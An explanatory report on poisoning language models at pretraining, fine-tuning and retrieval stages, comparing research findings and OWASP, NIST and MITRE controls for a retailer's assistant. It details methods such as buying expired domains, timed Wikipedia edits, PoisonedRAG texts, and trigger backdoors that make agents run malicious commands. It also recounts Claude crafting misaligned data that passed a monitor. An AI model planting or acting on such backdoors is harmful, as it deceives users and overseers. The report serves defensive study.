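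"Embedding poisoning" can refer to several attacks that have more exact names. Adding a forged document is retrieval poisoning, altering a vector is database tampering, and supplying a malicious embedding model is model poisoning. If a supplier's contract promises protection against "embedding poisoning", the retailer should ask which of these the supplier means.

### Retrieved text that becomes training data

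A document can also start as retrieval poisoning and end as training data poisoning. Suppose the forged notice stays in the retailer's index for ten days, and 40 customers a day ask about refunds. The assistant gives up to 400 false answers. Staff then delete the notice, but next month the retailer fine-tunes its model on 8,000 recent conversations, including the ones with false answers. Those conversations make up as much as 5% of the training data, and the model may now give the false deadline without retrieving anything.

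OWASP anticipated a version of this in 2023 with its scenario of a company that trains on unfiltered chat logs. In the 2025 version, OWASP says only that an attacker may insert misleading data through prompt injection, and no longer mentions that the company trains on it. Without that step, it is hard to see why the scenario belongs under poisoning instead of injection.

Neither argument is adequate for this case on its own. The argument for a separate entry depends on deleting the notice to fix the problem, which is no longer enough once the retailer trains on the answers. The one-family approach covers both stages, but the retailer's team might record a single poisoning incident and close it when they delete the notice.

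Recording this as two events is more accurate. Under NIST's scheme, the notice in the index is NISTAML.015 and the false answers in the fine-tuning data are NISTAML.013. In ATLAS, RAG Poisoning is followed by Training Data Poisoning, although the attacker did nothing new between the two. Deleting the notice resolves the first event. To resolve the second, the retailer has to remove the 400 conversations from its training data and, if it has already fine-tuned the model, go back to an earlier version or retrain it.

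## Do experiments show that the stages need separate treatment?

Experiments support separating retrieval poisoning from the poisoning of training data, but give weaker support for separating pretraining from fine-tuning. Those two stages differ in who can reach the data and how hard the damage is to repair, but much less in how the amount of poison affects an attack. Most of the language models in these studies are far smaller than the largest commercial ones, and the researchers did the poisoning themselves.

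### Who can reach the data?

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so.

In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys expired domains that appear in a dataset's list of web addresses. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or a similar dataset, COYO-700M.

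An old list is dangerous only if people still download from it. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They served no images, but they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The other way is frontrunning poisoning, in which the attacker edits a crowd-sourced site just before a snapshot is taken. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so the timing has to be exact. But the snapshot program goes through articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a particular one.

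Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already used split-view poisoning. They checked two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and content. One domain matched, and it belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. That search is several years old and covered only image datasets.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) uses an earlier estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia with well-timed edits. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open language model, so the attacker could have reached about 0.27% of that data. The reachable share may be smaller now. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer dataset, although a share of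 documents isn't strictly comparable with a share of text.

Graf and colleagues studied a broader route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a comment would get through each step between a random web page and a finished training set:

| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when a program extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
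| The page passes the filters for format, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. They simulated the comments instead of posting them, and they tested only one set of filters, so another developer's figure could be quite different. They also found that text in automated advertisements almost never reaches a training set, because the programs that collect pages don't capture it as text.

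There is less evidence on whether attackers can reach fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues argue that commercial developers often check this data by hand, which makes it harder to poison. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) says the danger lies in instruction data from human annotators or open-source collections. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, suggest that an attacker might get work with a contractor who supplies the data, but they add that the practicality of this has been studied less than that of poisoning web data. The common view that outsiders can't easily reach fine-tuning data is therefore plausible, but no one has tested it the way Carlini and colleagues tested access to web datasets. It also doesn't hold for a company that trains on what its customers type.

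An attacker's access to retrieval data depends on what the retailer's assistant searches. If it searches the open web, the attacker only needs to put text on a web page, as in pretraining poisoning. *RevPRAG* (2024) describes this case, in which a small amount of malicious text on a website reaches a RAG system. If the assistant searches only the retailer's own index, the attacker first has to get a text into that index.

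### How much poison does an attack need?

Researchers used to express the amount of poison as a share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, or 100 million tokens. Larger models train on more data, so if the required share is fixed, an attacker needs more text as models grow.

Souly and colleagues tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained 36 of the models on about 20 tokens per parameter and the other 36, all at the two smallest sizes, on about 10 or 40. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured the attack's success by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant the text had clearly broken down.

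With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens:

| Model | Training data | Poisoned text | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 420,000 tokens | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 420,000 tokens | 0.00016% |

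The share of poisoned data fell by a factor of about 22, but the attack worked about equally well. A developer who treats some percentage of bad data as harmless would have to lower that percentage with each larger model.

The figure of 250 documents applies to a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests a harder one, in which an agent that types commands on a user's computer downloads and runs an attacker's program. The smallest test used 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens in a dataset of 100 billion, which is close to the amount of text in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. After all later training, the agent produced the malicious command for only 1.4% of the prompts containing the trigger, even with 32 tries at each. That result comes from a single training run. The comparison isn't exact, because Souly and colleagues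 measured their backdoor before any later training, but it suggests that complicated behaviour needs more poisoned text.

In the same study, Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. This means that the number of poisoned examples is a better guide to the attack's success than their percentage at both stages, though the number needed may differ between them.

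The best-known early result on fine-tuning comes from *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). As Souly and colleagues summarise it, about 100 poisoned examples were enough to make the model T5 treat a chosen phrase as negative. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) adds that larger models seemed more susceptible in that work. T5 is now an old model, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

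In retrieval, the amount of malicious text needed depends on how many questions the attacker wants to affect. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), researchers added five malicious texts for each target question to a database of 2,681,468 clean ones. The system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the target questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that its attack used one text per question and got better results than earlier attacks.

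Five texts are about 0.0002% of that database. This share is similar to those in pretraining, but the two aren't comparable because a poisoned text only has to compete with the few documents that resemble the question. Adding a million documents about other subjects would therefore give the retailer little protection. The attacker also needs new texts for each question. Targeting 200 questions would take 1,000 texts at the earlier rate of five per question, or 200 at the later rate of one, while a single trigger can activate a backdoor in the model across many different prompts.

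### When clean data makes the poison stronger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in fine-tuning where adding clean data strengthened the effect of the poison instead of diluting it.

Their main experiment builds on an earlier finding that a model can pick up a trait from another copy's output, even if the output is unrelated to the trait. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for prompts with other names or no name, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

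Longer training doesn't explain the result. A copy of the model that was trained only on the poisoned lists for the same number of steps still gave no German answers. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean data, produced at most 4% German answers.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples settle an ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It tends to attribute German to the task, and this has no effect on ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without the name, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The researchers express this in a simple statistical model:

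$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

*L* is the fraction of the trait that the model shows when the trigger is present. *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's tendency to stay as it was, and act like *a* extra harmless examples of the task and *c* of the trigger.

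Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. If someone adds 100,000 clean examples of exactly the same kind, the last term falls from 30 to 0.015 and *L* rises to about 0.76. If the clean examples are completely unrelated, *q* is 0 and *L* stays at 0.03. The values 0.03 and 0.76 are close to the experiment's 0% and 72%, but the researchers picked the constants, so the match doesn't confirm the explanation. The formula also doesn't explain why a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

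The effect also appeared beyond German and lists of numbers, in a test where the poisoned examples showed an assistant following an instruction to exploit the way a task was scored. After training on 970 such examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, against 4.3% before training. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own normal answers to similar tasks, leaving only 194 poisoned examples, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction the rate was 4.5%, so a routine test would have missed the change.

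This seems to contradict Souly and colleagues, who found that clean data made little difference in fine-tuning. Both results may be right, because their training data already included, for every poisoned example, a harmful question without the trigger and a refusal. Their models therefore had the necessary contrast from the start, and the extra clean data consisted of ordinary instructions.

The finding matters most when the retailer combines data from several sources. Suppose it buys 5,000 support conversations from a supplier, all with the supplier's name in the opening line. It fine-tunes a trial model on them and finds nothing wrong. It then adds 100,000 of its own conversations, which have the same format but lack the supplier's name. The finished assistant may have a backdoor that the trial model did not. Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models, mostly by training adapters,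 and did not test pretraining. The attack also needed a minimum amount of poison, which for Qwen3-8B was about 500 poisoned lists with 100,000 clean ones.

### Does the poison survive later training?

A developer fine-tunes a pretrained model before releasing it, so poison from the web affects users only if it survives fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested this with models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for each of four purposes, then applied instruction tuning and preference training on clean data.

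Three of the four attacks survived. The first used a trigger that still made some models produce gibberish almost every time, and it also worked when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The second used a trigger to make models reveal their private instructions. The third had no trigger and made models prefer one product over another or state a false fact. The fourth, a backdoor meant to switch off the model's refusals, did not measurably survive. Its trigger often made those models produce incoherent text, but it did not make them more likely to give harmful answers.

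*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* gives stronger evidence that poisoning can survive later training. The researchers trained agents of three sizes on poisoned web text, then applied instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data. In the most successful version of the attack, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command for 92.0% of triggering prompts after instruction tuning and 92.7% after all three stages. The final rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent. The result depended heavily on the trigger and on how the researchers wrote the poisoned documents. With the same trigger and a different style of document, the largest agent's rate was 3.2%.

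Graf and colleagues found almost the reverse. They trained models to favour one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how much more often the poisoned model preferred the favoured company than a clean model did. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the results were:

| Model size | After pretraining | After clean instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
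| 1.3 billion parameters | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

The smaller model kept about 40% of the effect and the larger one about 14%, so here the larger model recovered better.

One possible explanation is that clean fine-tuning can correct a general preference but not a behaviour whose trigger never appears in the fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues' results don't fit this well, because the product preferences they planted survived without a trigger, and their backdoor to stop the model refusing requests failed with one. The studies also used different models, tasks and measures. A developer can't assume that fine-tuning will remove poison from a pretrained model, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule about which poison will last or whether larger models are more vulnerable.

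Poison from fine-tuning can also survive later training. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and others in which backdoors added by fine-tuning remained after safety training. Zhang and colleagues' own backdoor against refusals, planted in pretraining, did not remain. The stage could explain this difference, but the amount of poison could as easily explain it, because Hubinger's group used large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data. None of these studies planted the same poison at both stages of one model and compared what remained.

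More clean training of the same kind may help too. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model that switched from English to German after a trigger, using clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the earlier data, although every version of the backdoor had worked almost perfectly before the clean training.

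A poisoned document in a retrieval index doesn't have to survive training. If the retailer retrained its language model or replaced it with a competitor's, the forged refund notice would still be in the index. *PoisonedRAG* tested its attack with several language models and search methods, so a new model wouldn't necessarily resist it.

### How hard is it to find and remove?

The best time to stop poison in web data is before training, and even the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues describe need different defences. The maintainer of a list can stop split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Hashes don't help against frontrunning, because the official snapshot itself contains the poisoned version. To prevent frontrunning, Carlini and colleagues propose adding articles to the snapshot in random order or waiting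 long enough for moderators to undo bad edits.

Websites often resize or replace pictures, and hash checks reject these harmless changes too. When the researchers compared LAION-400M with its original release, about 183 million of its 408 million images had changed, and none of the domains they examined appeared malicious. A developer who accepted only exact matches would have lost at least 45% of the dataset.

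Filtering by content is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues expect filters to miss poison written in ordinary English, such as false product comparisons. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 7.2% of pages passed the filters with their genuine comments, and 5.5% passed with poisoned comments in their place. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed the cruder kinds of poison but left about two thirds of the false claims.

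A fine-tuning dataset may be small enough for people to read. Reading the retailer's 8,000 support conversations would take about 133 hours at a minute each, whereas a pretraining dataset is too large for anyone to read. But reading catches poisoned examples only if they look suspicious, and two recent studies suggest that they may not.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, told Anthropic's Claude to write fine-tuning data that would make a small research model misaligned. The data also had to pass an automated monitor similar to those the company uses for its own training. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately gave Claude an advantage. An outside attacker would rarely be able to practise against a company's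 monitor, and Anthropic has other defences. The experiment shows that data can pass such a monitor and still be unsafe, but it doesn't measure how often poisoned data would get past the checks a company uses in practice.

Clarke and colleagues' poisoned lists contained no German words, and a trial model trained on them behaved normally, so neither reading the data nor testing it separately would have revealed the danger. When they removed the names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. Developers might therefore strip out names, templates and other marks that reveal a source before they mix datasets, but the researchers have not tested this as a defence.

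Ordinary tests run after training do little to detect poisoning from either pretraining or fine-tuning. The largest poisoned agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* scored 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned fine-tuning left general abilities largely intact.

The two stages differ more in how much work it takes to repair the model. If the retailer learns that its fine-tuning data was bad, it can discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the one it had before. A laboratory with poisoned pretraining data may have to train from scratch, as Graf and colleagues point out. This difference follows from the order of the stages, so no experiment was needed to establish it.

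Retrieval poison can also be hard to detect. *PoisonedRAG* tested rewording the query before the search and looking for documents with unusual perplexity, and found neither sufficient. But once staff find a malicious document, they can delete it without retraining a model.

### Where do the experiments support a boundary?

| Stage | Access needed | Amount of poison | Survival through later training | Removal |
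|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Publishing or editing text on the web | 250 documents for a simple backdoor, probably more for complex behaviour | Often survives, but results conflict on the effect of model size | Hard to find, and may require training from scratch |
| Fine-tuning | Contributing to a public dataset, working as an annotator, or using a product that trains on its users' messages | About 100 examples in an early study, about 500 in a recent one | Survived safety training in one study | Can pass screening, but the developer can return to an earlier model |
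| Retrieval | Adding or editing a text that the system searches | One to five texts per question | Doesn't depend on training, and remains if the model changes | Hard to detect, but easy to delete once found |

Of the boundaries between stages, the one around retrieval has the best experimental support. The amount of poison needed depends on the number of questions targeted, and deleting the poisoned document removes the poison, while changing the model doesn't. The boundary doesn't hold for access, since one web page can end up in both a pretraining dataset and an assistant's search results.

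The case for treating pretraining and fine-tuning poisoning separately rests on attackers' access and the difficulty of repair. Hashing web files, for example, would do nothing about a dishonest annotator. The stages are less distinct in the amount of poison needed and in how hard it is to detect. Souly and colleagues found at both stages that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Poisoned data can also look harmless, and a poisoned model can pass ordinary tests, whichever stage the poison came from. Nobody has yet made the comparison that would settle whether the poison's survival differs between the stages.

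A larger gap concerns the stages that developers have added between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* lists these stages as an open question, because developers use them to give chosen data more weight and poison might persist differently there. A scheme with only two training stages would have to classify poisoning in these stages as pretraining or fine-tuning poisoning without evidence.

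The experiments also give little support for treating "embedding" as a third stage of training. Only one of them, by Carlini and colleagues, poisoned an embedding model. They trained OpenCLIP, which computes comparable vectors for pictures and captions, on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model then mislabeled a chosen picture in 60% of their tests. An attacker would replace the images by buying a web domain, and the damage would be in the model's parameters, just as when someone poisons a language model's pretraining data.

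## Do the three frameworks recommend different controls for different stages?

OWASP, NIST and MITRE recommend almost the same controls for poisoned pretraining data as for poisoned fine-tuning data. Their advice changes more when the attacker tampers with a finished model or with documents the system retrieves. NIST and MITRE have separate controls for retrieval, while OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry recommends retrieval as a remedy.

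### From seven measures to ten

OWASP listed seven measures against training data poisoning in 2023, and OWASP lists ten in the 2025 edition. The newer list is only slightly broader, because OWASP divided some of the old measures. This table matches the two lists by content, using OWASP's own numbering:

| Measure | 2023 | 2025 | Where it can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record where data came from | 1 | 1 | Any training stage |
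| Verify that data and sources are legitimate | 2 | 1 | Any training stage |
| Vet the companies that supply data | – | 2 | Any training stage |
| Use separate data or models for separate purposes | 3 | 4 | Mainly fine-tuning |
| Keep the model away from unintended data sources | 4 | 3, 5 | Pretraining, perhaps retrieval |
| Filter out hostile data | 5 | 3 | Any training stage |
| Keep earlier versions of datasets | – | 6 | Any training stage |
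| Put users' information in a vector database | – | 7 | Retrieval, in place of training |
| Make training resistant to outliers | 6 | 8 | Any training stage |
| Stage trial attacks on the model | 7 | 8 | After training |
| Watch the training loss and the model's behaviour | 7 | 9 | During and after training |
| Compare outputs with trusted sources | – | 2 | After training |
| Use RAG and grounding | – | 10 | Retrieval |

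OWASP recommends a machine learning bill of materials, which lists the datasets and other components used to build a model.

OWASP ties few of these measures to a stage. In 2023 it described outlier detection as a way to keep hostile data out of fine-tuning, but in 2025 it recommended anomaly detection without mentioning fine-tuning.

In 2023 OWASP usefully advised developers to verify model cards and have people review the model's responses. It dropped both recommendations in 2025, although that edition added models from public repositories to the entry. None of the ten measures would have the retailer scan a model file or check its signature. A reader worried about malware in such a file would have to turn to the Supply Chain entry.

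Both OWASP editions recommend federated learning as a way to make a model more robust. But Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers designed most model poisoning attacks for this setting, in which hostile participants can send in harmful changes. A company that adopted federated learning to prevent poisoning could make its model easier to poison.

The same measure can also work very differently at two stages. Measure 9 in the 2025 list tells developers to monitor the training loss, which is high when the model predicts its training text badly. Suppose the average loss is 2 for clean tokens and 10 for poisoned ones. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, poison made up 0.00016% of the data, so it would raise the overall average by 0.0000016 × 8, or about 0.00001, which is too little to notice. If 5% of the tokens in the retailer's support conversations were equally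 unusual, the average would rise by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, which would be easy to see. But conversations that give a false refund date read much like the others, so their loss would probably be ordinary.

### Can retrieval be both a remedy and a weakness?

Two of the new measures rely on retrieval. Measure 7 recommends keeping users' information in a vector database. Measure 10 recommends RAG and grounding (tying answers to source documents) to reduce hallucinations, the false statements a model makes up. In the same edition, OWASP lists Vector and Embedding Weaknesses among its ten main risks, with poisoned documents as one example, but neither measure refers to that entry.

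Measure 7 is compatible with the warning, because it protects the model's parameters and the warning concerns the index. Suppose a customer falsely tells the retailer's assistant that the refund deadline is 90 days. If the retailer trains on the chat, the claim may have little effect because it is in only one of 8,000 conversations, but staff can't be sure of removing it without retraining. If the retailer instead puts the claim in a shared vector database, the next customer who asks about refunds could receive it within seconds, but staff can delete it.

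That would be a good exchange under two conditions. The system should search only the notes of the customer who is asking, so that a false note can't reach anyone else. The retailer also has to keep answers based on those notes out of later training data, or the claim may end up in the parameters anyway. OWASP's measure includes neither condition.

Measure 10 is harder to defend as a control against poisoning. It could help if the model had picked up a false refund date from poisoned training data, provided its answer followed the genuine policy in the index instead. It would do little against a backdoor that makes the assistant approve refunds whatever the policy says. The measure makes sense as advice about accuracy, but a company that adds an index to follow it gives attackers a new place to plant text, and so needs the controls for an index as well.

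### NIST's controls by type of attack

In their chapter on predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues organise controls by what the attacker is trying to do to the model:

| Attack | Main controls | Limits that NIST acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Cleaning the training data, training methods that resist outliers | Ordinary performance measures usually reveal the damage, but only once a model exists |
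| Targeted poisoning | Access controls, data cleaning, records of origin, differential privacy | Very hard to prevent, and differential privacy may reduce accuracy |
| Backdoor poisoning | Data cleaning, reconstructing the trigger, inspecting and repairing the model, certified defences | Most methods are for image classifiers with fixed triggers |
| Model poisoning | Rejecting suspicious updates in federated learning, inspecting the model | Attackers can evade the rejection rules, and supply chain attacks remain an open problem |

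Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the trained model. It was developed to protect personal data, but it also limits the effect of a poisoned example.

Vassilev and colleagues write in their generative AI chapter that poisoning mitigations "largely overlap" with those for predictive AI. This is true of the general advice, but several of the technical methods transfer less well. Whether a company is training a fraud detector or a chatbot, it can restrict who edits its data, record where the data came from and filter out suspicious examples.

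One certified defence splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. Suppose the retailer trains 11 fraud detectors this way. Nine classify a payment as genuine, while two classify it as fraudulent. Each poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Three changed votes would make the result 6 to 5, still genuine, and a fourth would reverse it. The retailer therefore knows that no three inserted examples could have changed this decision, even if it can't find them.

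To do the same for a foundation model, a laboratory would have to train 11 models, each on an eleventh of the data, and find a way to count votes when the 11 answers are worded differently.

Another method, Region of Non-Interest, tests each training example by checking whether accuracy falls when the developer adds it. If one test took ten minutes, testing 8,000 support conversations would take about 56 days, and testing trillions of tokens of web text would be infeasible. The test questions would also have to cover the subject of the attack, since a false refund date doesn't affect answers about opening hours.

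In NIST's guidance, Vassilev and colleagues list fine-tuning, retraining and pruning (removing parts of the network) as ways to repair a model after someone has detected a backdoor. But elsewhere they warn that backdoors can survive fine-tuning. The two statements are consistent if the repair targets a known backdoor and someone tests the result.

For generative AI, NIST also recommends that developers verify web downloads, filter their data and scan model files for conventional vulnerabilities. Scanning doesn't reveal how a poisoned model behaves, so Vassilev and colleagues mention two newer approaches. One uses mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to look for features associated with a backdoor. The other tries to detect and counteract triggers in the input.

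Their last recommendation is that developers treat the model as an untrusted component and design the application to limit the harm its output can do, which doesn't depend on finding the poison. The retailer could have ordinary software check the purchase date and amount before paying any refund, whatever the assistant decided. The check would work the same way whether the bad decision came from a web page, a support conversation, an adapter or a forged notice.

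### How hash checking works, and what it misses

Only one of NIST's poisoning controls is specific to web-scale data. It compares each download with a published cryptographic hash to guard against split-view poisoning.

A simple checksum shows how a hash can reveal a change. It numbers the letters of the alphabet from 1 to 26, multiplies each letter's number by its position in the word, and adds the results. "Refund" gives 18 + 10 + 18 + 84 + 70 + 24 = 224. "Refuse" gives 18 + 10 + 18 + 84 + 95 + 30 = 255, so a reader who expected 224 would know that the word had changed. This checksum is easy to fool because many other strings of letters also give 224. With a sound cryptographic hash, nobody has a practical way to produce a different file with the same value.

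For a web dataset, the provider downloads each page, computes its hash and publishes the hash beside the page's address. Months later, a laboratory downloads the page from the same address and computes the hash again. If an attacker has bought the domain and replaced the page, the hashes differ and the laboratory discards the page.

The check only confirms that the page is the one the provider saw. If the page already contained false text when the provider computed the hash, as with frontrunning or a planted comment, the hashes match and the poison gets through. A laboratory that collects its own web pages can't run this check, because it has no earlier hash to compare them with.

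The provider should also sign the list of hashes or distribute it through a separate channel, because an attacker who can edit the list can replace a page's hash along with the page. An intruder might later alter the files on the laboratory's own servers, and the laboratory would catch this only by checking the hashes again just before training.

Harmless changes cause false alarms, and Carlini and colleagues found that these could make a developer lose almost half of an image dataset. Developers therefore have to choose between losing good data and accepting pages that nobody has checked since they changed.

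NIST recommends hashes for web-scale data, but they work at any stage where a trusted earlier version exists. The retailer could use them to check a downloaded instruction dataset. It could also record a hash for every document that staff approve for the index and have the search system ignore everything else, including the forged refund notice. This would suit the returns policy but not customer reviews, which arrive too fast for staff to approve each one.

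### The mitigations that MITRE attaches to each technique

In ATLAS, MITRE connects each mitigation to particular techniques, so a reader can look up an attack and see the recommended controls. These are the connections in the July 2026 file for the techniques that bear most directly on poisoning:

| Technique | Mitigations |
|---|---|
| AML.T0020 Training Data Poisoning | Limit Model Artifact Release, Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest, Sanitize Training Data, Validate AI Model, AI Bill of Materials, Maintain AI Dataset Provenance, AI Red Team |
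| AML.T0115.000 Datasets (publishing) | Sanitize Training Data |
| AML.T0115.001 Models (publishing) | Validate AI Model, Vulnerability Scanning |
| AML.T0010.002 Data (supply chain) | Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest, Sanitize Training Data, Verify AI Artifacts, Maintain AI Dataset Provenance, AI Red Team |
| AML.T0010.003 Model (supply chain) | Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest, Predictive AI Ensembles, Validate AI Model, Code Signing, AI Model Distribution Methods, AI Red Team |
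| AML.T0018.000 Poison AI Model | Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest, Sanitize Training Data, Validate AI Model, Code Signing, Maintain AI Dataset Provenance, AI Red Team |
| AML.T0018.001 Modify AI Model Architecture | Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest, Validate AI Model, Code Signing, AI Red Team |
| AML.T0018.002 Embed Malware | Code Signing |
| AML.T0018.003 Modify Prompt Construction Logic | None |
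| AML.T0070 RAG Poisoning | Generative AI Guardrails, AI Red Team |
| AML.T0071 False RAG Entry Injection | Generative AI Guardrails |
| AML.T0080.000 Memory | Memory Hardening, AI Red Team |

MITRE's Training Data Poisoning technique covers both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the two stages have the same seven mitigations. OWASP and NIST also recommend most of these: restricting access, cleaning the data, recording its origin and testing the model. MITRE includes Limit Model Artifact Release because published datasets can be a target for poisoning. For instance, an attacker can use a public list of web addresses to choose which domains to buy. Withholding that list conflicts with NIST's advice to publish it with hashes for everyone to check.

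MITRE now lists two mitigations for RAG Poisoning, AI Red Team and Generative AI Guardrails. PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry showed none in May 2026. MITRE created AI Red Team on 21 July 2026. Generative AI Guardrails dates from 2025, but MITRE revised it on 31 July 2026. Its current description includes filtering retrieved documents before they reach the model.

MITRE recommends that the red team plant controlled false or malicious content in the sources a system indexes, then use the results to improve source approval, records of origin, content checks and filtering. These controls resemble those for training data, but MITRE doesn't directly attach its mitigations for data cleaning or dataset provenance to RAG Poisoning. The retailer could therefore easily keep records of origin for support conversations but not for the product descriptions in its index, which would make it harder for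 staff who find one forged document to learn what else its author supplied.

MITRE's two mitigations for RAG Poisoning also don't cover recovery. Under Memory Hardening, MITRE tells developers to keep known good versions of an agent's memory and to quarantine or roll back suspicious records, and the same advice would suit a document index.

MITRE sometimes lists a suitable control under a related technique, so an analyst who checks only one technique may miss it. For example, MITRE links Embed Malware only to Code Signing, although the description of Vulnerability Scanning is largely about finding dangerous code in pickle files. MITRE links scanning to the techniques for publishing such a file and for running it. Similarly, Modify Prompt Construction Logic has no mitigations of its own, but its parent technique, Manipulate AI Model, has four.

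### Four attacks in three frameworks

Four attacks on the retailer's assistant illustrate how the lists apply. In the first, an attacker alters web pages that end up in a laboratory's pretraining data. In the second, the retailer fine-tunes on a poisoned public instruction dataset. In the third, it installs a downloaded adapter that contains a backdoor. In the fourth, an attacker gets a malicious document into the retailer's index.

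The OWASP column takes its labels from the 2025 edition and its controls from that edition's poisoning entry. The 2026 edition's poisoning entry, LLM05:2026, covers all four attacks.

| Attack | OWASP | NIST | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered web pages | LLM04:2025. Records of origin, filtering, dataset versions, monitoring | NISTAML.013. Hash checks, filtering, records of origin | AML.T0115.000, AML.T0010.002, AML.T0020. Eight mitigations |
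| Poisoned instruction dataset | LLM04:2025, LLM03:2025. The same, plus vetting the supplier | NISTAML.013. Filtering, access controls, records of origin | The same three techniques and eight mitigations |
| Adapter with a backdoor | LLM03:2025, and the title of LLM04:2025 fits. Trial attacks, monitoring of behaviour | NISTAML.051. File scanning, model inspection, trigger detection, treating the model as untrusted | AML.T0018.000, AML.T0115.001, AML.T0010.003. Nine mitigations |
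| Malicious indexed document | LLM08:2025, plus LLM01:2025 if it contains instructions. Only sandboxing, if the index counts as a data source | NISTAML.015. Separate mitigations for indirect prompt injection | AML.T0070, plus AML.T0051 if it contains instructions. Two mitigations, or seven with AML.T0051 |

OWASP's entry names split-view poisoning, which uses altered web pages, but doesn't recommend the hash check that would catch it. Its closest measure is data version control, which records each version of a dataset so that later changes can be detected. If the altered page is in the first version the laboratory downloads, there is no earlier version to compare it with. MITRE recommends checksums under Verify AI Artifacts, but attaches them to the supply chain technique, not to Training Data Poisoning. Only NIST recommends hashes specifically for this attack.

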